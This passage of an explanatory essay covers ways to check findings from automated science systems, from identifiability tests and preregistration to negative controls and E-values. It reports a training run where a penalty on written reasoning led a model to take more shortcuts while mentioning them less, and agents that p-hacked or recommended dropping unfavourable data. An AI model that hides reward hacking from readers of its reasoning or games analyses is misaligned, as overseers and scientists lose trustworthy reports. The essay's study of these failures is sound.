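| −1 to 1 (no information) | 2 | 2 |
| −0.3 to 0.7 (what the records show without assumptions) | 1 | 1 |
| 0 to 0.4 (with assumptions that rule out everything else) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Exactly 0.4 | 0 | 16 |

A system that ignores the records receives twice the penalty of one that uses them, so needless vagueness is penalized without anyone having to decide whether the question was answerable. Claiming exactly 0.4 gives the best score if A is true, but at even odds its average penalty is 8. But somebody still has to learn the true effect before they can compute the score.

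### Rewarding the reasoning

Because the true effect is often unknown, builders may want to score how the system reached its conclusion. This could also help when a system is right by luck. Suppose it asserted model A from the records alone, and a trial later supported A. A score for right answers would reward the habit that the builders want to remove, but a grader who read the system's reasoning could see that it never considered a hidden common cause. Thais and colleagues' suggestion to reward each sound step is appealing partly for this reason.

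Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, so that reasoning can be graded too. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports that the written text is not always a full account of the model's reasoning. Using those grades in training can make the account less complete.

Google reported an accidental example in October 2026. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied by mistake to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of scoring well without doing the task properly. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*:

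| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words associated with shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without any mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model was probably taking more shortcuts and mentioning them less, so someone who read only its reasoning would have thought the problem was going away. If shortcuts became 26 percent more common, as the solutions suggest, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible during grading, mentions stayed about constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

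This was one small run and not part of any model that Google released. Even at the end, the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts. A penalty for admitting a shortcut is also cruder than a reward for sound steps, and a careful grader might do better. I still expect the same pressure in both cases, because the model learns which text scores well. The hospital's system could learn to omit the sentence "this assumes that no infection affects both" if graders marked it down, or to recite it if they rewarded it. Either way, it could keep the assumption and still report the 200 prevented illnesses.

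Google gave the accident as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The same policy seems sensible for automated science. People can read the reasoning to look for problems, and the objective can score things people can check, such as whether the code reproduces the numbers and whether the conclusion follows from the report's assumptions.

### Where software can check the claim itself

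In mathematics, builders can avoid most of these difficulties by using a proof checker, a program that takes a theorem and a proof in a formal language and tests whether every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. If the proof passes, the theorem follows from the axioms, regardless of how the system found the proof, whether its written reasoning was honest, or how confident it was.

A large search is also much less dangerous here, because a sound checker rejects bad proofs just as reliably when there are a million of them. Li therefore treats a theorem as established once a trusted checker has accepted its proof, without requiring replication. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended and decide whether the theorem is interesting. Li also warns against applying a checked result to parts of the world that the formal statement does not describe.

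The 3-SAT puzzles are a mixed case. A computer can check a proposed solution to any one puzzle by going through its conditions, but any claim about how a program will perform on larger puzzles is a prediction, and the expert's objective went wrong on that prediction.

Causal claims, too, can be checked only partly by software. Given a causal graph and a list of measured variables, software can often determine whether an effect is identified, because that is a mathematical question. Builders could automate that part of the gate, so that even a fluently written claim would fail if its own assumptions did not support it. But software would pass the hospital's claim if the graph contained only an arrow from the protein to the illness. Somebody would have to test the patients for an infection to find out whether the graph should include one.

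## Checks to make before a finding is reported

Software can often work out from a causal graph whether an effect is identified. It can run a similar test on a scientific model written as equations, and the test takes little enough computation that a system can run it before collecting more data.

### Whether the data can answer the question

When an automated science system stops improving, it may not have searched well enough, or its data may not contain the answer. *LLM-IDEA* (Shetty and Braga-Neto, 2026) describes a system that tries to tell these problems apart. Its language models propose equations and experiments, and ordinary mathematical software calculates what the experiments could reveal.

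The software starts with a sensitivity matrix. The matrix has a row for each measurement and a column for each unknown constant in the equation. Each entry is the rate at which the predicted measurement changes as the constant changes. Suppose the equation is y = abx, the system can set x and measure y, and its current estimates are a = 2 and b = 3. Then y changes with a at a rate of bx, or 3x, and with b at a rate of ax, or 2x:

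| x | Change in y per unit of a | Change in y per unit of b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 15 | 10 |

The two columns are proportional, so a small change in a has the same effect on every measurement as a slightly larger change in b. The rank of a matrix is the number of its columns that carry independent information. Here the rank is 1, but there are two unknowns. The software also reports the direction in which the constants can move without affecting the predictions. In this case it is (2, −3), which means raising a by 2 parts while lowering b by 3:

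2 × 3x − 3 × 2x = 0

The data can show that ab is 6, but a and b could be 2 and 3, or 4 and 1.5. Measuring y at more values of x won't help. Measuring a separately adds the row (1, 0) to the matrix and raises its rank to 2, so b can then be calculated from the product.

LLM-IDEA gives one of three verdicts:

| What the software finds | Verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The data determine every constant | Keep searching | y = ax + bx², measured at x = 1 and x = 2 |
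| The data leave something open that another experiment of this kind could settle | Run a better experiment of the same kind | y = ax + bx², measured only at x = 1 |
| No experiment of this kind can settle what the data leave open | Change the kind of experiment | y = abx, measured at any x |

For the last verdict, the software tries to prove by algebra that the predictions stay the same in every experiment the system is allowed to run. If it has a simulator but no formula, it tests a sample of experiments, which gives evidence but not a proof.

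For example, a standard model of a drug taken by mouth has four constants. Two of them, the fraction of the dose that reaches the blood and the volume that the drug spreads through, affect the drug's concentration only through their ratio, so the rank is 3. The software calculated that taking four times as many blood samples, or sampling for 72 hours instead of 24, would leave the rank at 3. Giving some doses by injection into a vein, as pharmacologists already do, would raise it to 4, because the whole dose then reaches the blood.

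The hospital's system could run the same check. Suppose it writes the difference in illness between the high-protein and low-protein groups as e + c, where e is the protein's effect and c is the contribution of a hidden common cause. Both columns of the matrix contain only 1s, so the records determine only the sum, 0.4. In model A, where the protein causes the illness, e is 0.4 and c is 0. In model B, where an infection causes both the high protein and the illness, e is 0 and c is 0.4. The system would conclude that it needs a different kind of experiment.

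But a system whose model did not include a hidden cause would leave out c. Its matrix would then have a single column and full rank, so the software would return an instruction to keep searching. The check identifies questions that can't be answered from the data under the system's own model, but it misses whatever that model leaves out. This is a serious weakness in the cases where people most need the check.

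### How well the check has worked

Shetty and Braga-Neto applied the software to ODEBench, a public collection of 63 systems of differential equations, 62 of which have unknown constants. The software found that 60 of the 62 were identifiable from the starting data that another discovery system receives. One of the other two, a model of harvesting, needed an additional run from a different starting point. The other was a model of a charging capacitor. No permitted experiment can determine its voltage, resistance and capacitance all together, because doubling the first two and halving the third produces the same charge curve.

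The sweep took minutes and suggests that identifiability is rarely the obstacle on this benchmark, although the data were favorable, with no noise and every variable measured. The check can also give false reassurance. The first attempt wrongly reported that the capacitor's constants were identifiable, because rounding errors hid that any one of the three columns in its matrix can be calculated from the other two. Shetty and Braga-Neto fixed this with more exact calculations.

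DiscoverPhysics is a benchmark in which language models experiment on simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics. A model has to predict how objects move and explain the law, and another language model grades the explanation. In two of the eleven public worlds, the top grade required the model to attribute the force to a "fractional operator" rather than an ordinary power law. The two descriptions give exactly the same force in those worlds, so no permitted experiment could distinguish them.

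Thirteen models had taken the benchmark. The table counts each pairing of a model with a world in which its predicted motions were accurate:

| Could experiments settle what the grader asked? | Accurate predictions | Failed the explanation grade |
|---|---|---|
| No | 15 | 15 |
| Only with experiments other than the default one | 22 | 14 |
| Yes, with the default experiment | 9 | 5 |

The difference between the top and bottom rows would arise by chance about 1 percent of the time. However, 11 of the 15 failures came from one world, where the grading guide also wrongly described the force as fading more slowly with distance than the usual law in two dimensions, when it faded faster. Those failures may be partly due to that mistake. The other world had four failures out of four, which is too few to establish a difference from five out of nine. The algebra is more convincing than the failure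 counts because it shows that the benchmark rewarded a claim that no evidence could support.

There is less evidence that the check helps a system make discoveries. In a live test of five decisions, a language model chose the right kind of new experiment three times. In a larger test on an invented law, the system inferred a hidden property in all eight runs where the data made this possible, and in one of the eight where they did not. But in the successful runs, the system was also told that the bodies had an unobserved property.

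Shetty and Braga-Neto acknowledge two more limits. The check tests only small changes around the current estimates, so it can miss a separate solution further away. In the drug model, for example, swapping the absorption and elimination rates and adjusting the fraction absorbed produces the same blood concentrations. The result also depends on which quantities the system treats as known. In a predator-prey model, measurements of the prey alone determine all four rates if the initial number of predators is known, but not otherwise.

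Builders can also test the analysis code before running it on real data. *Automated Synthesis and Adversarial Validation of Executable Causal Research Pipelines* (2026) proposes simulating, for each identification assumption, a set of patients who violate it, and requiring the code to detect and report the violation. The hospital's program would fail this test if it received records generated from model B and reported that lowering the protein would prevent 200 illnesses. The test catches code that ignores a violation, but only if someone has thought to simulate that violation.

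### Fixing the plan before seeing the results

An agent with an answerable question can still search the data for an answer that looks good. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four leading agents simulated data containing no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported statistically significant results between 54 and 98 percent of the time, whereas a valid test would do so 5 percent of the time. Some corrected for running many tests, but this didn't solve the problem because they had also used the data to decide which tests to count.

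Reviewers may not notice such a search in the finished report. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents assigned opposing beliefs often drew opposite conclusions from the same data, and many of their reports passed a methodological review. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent in everyday use, where it helped staff run A/B tests (comparisons of two versions of a product). The staff wanted positive results, and in some sessions the agent recommended p-hacking, such as removing readings from unfavourable days.

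The usual remedy is preregistration, in which researchers record their hypothesis and planned analysis before they see the results. Bisht and colleagues want AI scientists to file every hypothesis in a public, machine-readable registry before running any simulation or laboratory test. Software can do this with one automatic request, which is much less work than preregistration is for people. A registry would also preserve the failures that journals rarely publish. Getting everyone to use it would be difficult, and Bisht and colleagues have not tested the proposal.

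Preregistration catches hypotheses and analyses that somebody chose because of the results. It also shows how many attempts a system made, so a reader who sees 1,000 registered hypotheses can tell that 50 significant results could be due to chance. But it doesn't address confounding, so the hospital's system could register its claim about the protein in advance, follow the plan exactly and still be wrong. A registration date also doesn't prove that nobody looked at the data before registering.

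Gunsilius and colleagues accept that a complete plan would prevent the problem they measured, but they point out that it gives up the flexibility that makes agents useful. Their alternative relies on being able to reset an agent and run it again. After the agent reports an analysis, they rerun the agent on many subsamples of the data and compare how often it chooses the same analysis when the result looks favourable with how often it does so overall.

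Suppose an agent reports a p-value of 0.02, and it picks that analysis three times as often on subsamples where the p-value is at least that low. By Bayes's rule, if there is no effect, the chance of a p-value this low given that the agent picked the analysis is

3 × 0.02 = 0.06

so the result is no longer significant at the 5 percent level. In simulations, the full method brought the false positive rate down to nearly 5 percent. In one reanalysis of published data, GPT-6-Luna tried to restrain its own search but still chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. The method requires many additional runs, an agent whose habits are stable, and instructions that nobody revised after seeing results. Like preregistration, it doesn't address confounding.

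### Looking for an effect where there should be none

A negative control is a test in which the claimed effect should be absent. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of a study that finds that a law had an effect before it was passed. That result suggests that something other than the law caused the effect.

One kind of negative control uses scrambled data. A researcher shuffles the illness labels among the patients, which destroys any real connection with the protein, and checks whether the system still reports a discovery. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, explain why this matters using the likelihood ratio:

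strength of evidence = P(convincing result | claim is true) / P(convincing result | claim is false)

AI can make almost any result look convincing, so the strength of the evidence depends mostly on the bottom of the fraction, and a negative control measures it. Kamitani and Shirakawa insist that the control must go through the whole analysis, including the step that chooses what to report. In their illustrative figures, a true claim looks convincing 90 percent of the time and a false one 2 percent of the time, which gives a ratio of 45. If the system makes 20 independent attempts and reports the best, a false claim will produce at least one convincing result with probability

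1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

and the ratio falls to about 3. A researcher who ran only the winning analysis on shuffled data would still measure 2 percent and greatly overestimate the evidence. Repeating the full search on 100 shuffled datasets costs about 100 times as much as the original search, so researchers will be tempted to take this shortcut.

Shuffled labels can expose excessive searching and some programming errors, but not confounding, because shuffling removes confounded associations too. To detect confounding, researchers need a negative control outcome, which is something that the hidden cause affects and the proposed cause does not. Suppose the infection in model B also causes a rash in 50 percent of infected patients, compared with 10 percent of others, and biologists know that the protein cannot cause a rash. Since 75 percent of the high-protein group and 25 percent of the low-protein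 group are infected, the rates would be

high protein: 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 40 percent

low protein: 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 20 percent

The difference would warn the hospital that the groups differ in something besides the protein, even if nobody had thought of an infection. It would not show how much of the illness the hidden cause explains.

The result depends heavily on the choice of outcome, as *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) points out. If the hospital had compared broken bones instead, the two groups would probably have matched under either model, which would have been falsely reassuring. If the protein did cause rashes, comparing rashes would raise a false alarm. Some systems therefore also use positive controls. *DoAtlas-1* (2026) checks whether a clinical research system recovers well-established relationships and how often it reports relationships between unrelated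 things.

### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Sensitivity analysis estimates how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain a finding. The statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues used this reasoning in 1959 to defend the link between smoking and lung cancer. They showed that a hidden trait could account for the whole association only if it was more common among smokers than nonsmokers by at least the same factor as lung cancer was.

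The high-protein group has twice the illness rate of the low-protein group, a risk ratio of 2. By Cornfield's argument, a hidden cause that explained the whole difference would have to be at least twice as common in the high-protein group. The infection in model B meets this condition because it is three times as common in that group.

A more recent measure, the E-value, also considers how strongly the hidden cause affects the illness. If the cause is up to r times as common in the high group and multiplies the risk of illness by up to s, the largest risk ratio it can produce alone is

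r × s / (r + s − 1)

In model B, r is 3 and s is 5, since all infected patients become ill, compared with 20 percent of the others. The formula gives 15/7, or about 2.1, which is enough to explain a risk ratio of 2. The E-value is the strength needed if r and s are equal:

E = 2 + √(2 × (2 − 1)) ≈ 3.4

A physician can then consider whether a hidden cause of roughly that strength is plausible. For an infection it probably is.

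This calculation identifies findings that a weak hidden cause could explain. It cannot show whether such a cause exists, and a large E-value may reassure people who have not thought of a strong one. It also doesn't detect reverse causation. In model C, the illness raises the protein and there is no confounder, but the E-value is still 3.4.

Thinking of possible confounders is harder than calculating an E-value, which takes one line of code. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (Xiang, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini on calculating E-values, interpreting them and suggesting confounders, and concluded that the models can help when given structured prompts. For the hospital, a list of confounders that included untested infections would be more useful than the E-value.

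### Testing in new environments

Another check is whether a relationship is the same in different environments. McCormick cites invariant causal prediction, which uses data from several environments to search for a set of variables such that, once their values are known, the probability of the outcome is the same in every environment. The method assumes that the environments may change the causes of the outcome but not how the outcome responds to them.

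Under model B, the protein would fail this test at a second hospital with fewer infections, because a smaller share of its high-protein patients would be ill. If both hospitals then measured the infection, it would pass, because all infected patients and 20 percent of uninfected patients would become ill at each hospital.

Testing whether an association holds elsewhere catches associations that depend on local conditions, including ones caused by an unmeasured confounder. It misses a confounder that is equally common everywhere, and it can reject a real cause if the places differ in some unrelated way. The effort required varies a great deal, since another hospital may already have suitable records, whereas a biologist may have to grow new cells.

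When hidden confounding is strong, checks on existing data may leave a system with little to report. *CIVeX* (2026) tests a program that checks whether the evidence supports an action before a language-model agent takes it. With moderate confounding, the version that could not run experiments scored 2.04 on the benchmark's scale, compared with 1.43 for always declining to act. With strong confounding, that version also declined every action, so both scored 0.99. Allowing experiments added 1.25 to the score. These experiments were free and unbiased, which real ones seldom are.

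### Running several checks together

The most direct evidence that such checks can stop false findings comes from brain imaging. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CONFIRM*, built a system in which a language model writes the analysis plan and fixed code decides whether the system may report the result. Before reading any outcome data, the system locks the plan and gives it a cryptographic hash, a code computed from the plan's contents that would reveal any later change. In its strictest mode, a claim has to pass five tests:

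| Test | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Search history | The result is still significant after correction for every test the agent tried |
| Measured confounders | The analysis adjusts for any recorded difference in site, scanner or software between the groups |
| Power | The study has at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a modest effect |
| Stability | At least 60 percent of reasonable alternative analyses agree |
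| Replication | The effect is significant and in the same direction in separate data |

For the first test, the code uses the largest of three counts: the tests the agent declared, the tests in its log, and the brain features it fitted. This way, the code does not rely on the agent's own count.

Wei and colleagues tried the system on 150 claims with deliberate flaws, such as too few participants or groups from different scanning sites. It accepted at most 3 percent of them, while other methods accepted 23 to 38 percent. Language models acting as judges endorsed findings that came from differences between sites, even when given evidence of the problem. When the researchers used their tests to audit an existing agent, the share of flawed claims it accepted fell from 23 percent to zero, and it kept the claims that the literature supported.

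These are strong results, but the flaws closely matched those the tests check for. A claim with too few participants fails the power test almost by definition. The confounder test covers only measured variables, so the benchmark doesn't show how often CONFIRM would accept a claim like the hospital's, where nobody had recorded the infection. CONFIRM accepted at most 61 percent of the claims that the literature supports, and a laboratory that followed it would hold back the rest. Holding back that many may be worthwhile when a false finding would lead to patients getting the wrong drug, but may not be when the next step is a cheap experiment.

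All of this evidence comes from a benchmark. A field trial would have to track the findings a system released and those it withheld, and compare how many of each later held up.

### What the report should say

After the checks, a system has to describe what it found without claiming more than the evidence supports. McCormick proposes three standards for this. The first is a mechanism card, a short appendix to any explanation of how something works. The card lists the assumptions about the mechanism and about how the measurements relate to it, along with what those assumptions identify and leave open. It must also include at least one result that would refute the explanation.

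If more than one answer fits the evidence, the system should also include a multiplicity statement that lists those answers and any conclusions they share. The remaining standard is mechanism-discriminating evaluation, which means the system should test its explanation in situations where the alternatives predict different results, such as an intervention or a new environment.

A report on the protein that followed these standards could be quite short:

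| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Prediction | In patients like these, about 80 percent of those with high protein and 40 percent of those with low protein are ill. |
| Effect of the protein | Not identified. Without further assumptions, a high level could change the chance of illness by anything from −30 to +70 percentage points. |
| Assumptions that would narrow the range | If high protein never prevents illness, and the high group is at least as prone to illness as the low group at any given protein level, the effect is between 0 and 40 points. The records cannot confirm either assumption. |
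| Assumption about measurement | The blood test is equally accurate in ill and healthy patients. |
| Surviving explanations | The protein causes the illness, an untested infection causes both, the illness raises the protein, or some combination of these. |
| Sensitivity to a hidden cause | One about 3.4 times as common in the high group, which also multiplied the risk of illness by 3.4, could explain the whole association. |
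| Deciding trial | Randomly give high-protein patients either a drug that lowers the protein or a placebo. If the protein causes all of the difference, about 40 percent of the treated patients should be ill. If it causes none, about 80 percent should be. |
| Result that would refute the causal claim | The drug lowers the protein, but the treated patients are ill as often as the others. |

The deciding trial would need only 110 patients in each group to have about a 90 percent chance of detecting an effect half as large as the one in model A. It would not show whether the infection or reverse causation was the right explanation, but physicians could decide against the drug without knowing that.

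McCormick's standards are proposals, and no study has shown that they prevent mistakes. A language model could write a fluent card for a false claim, and a reader might trust the claim more because the card looked thorough. The list of surviving explanations is also limited to those the system generated. Naming a result that would refute the claim gives some protection, because other researchers can test for that result without trusting the rest of the card.

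McCormick also suggests how to test whether systems can write such reports. Researchers would give each system problems whose full set of compatible answers is already known, then check whether it covers that set, keeps incompatible explanations apart, proposes a useful test and gives a single answer only when the evidence identifies one. Measuring how the reports affect readers would require a separate test. A hospital could give some physicians the report on the protein and others the original claim of 200 prevented illnesses, then compare how many in each group would prescribe the drug before a trial.
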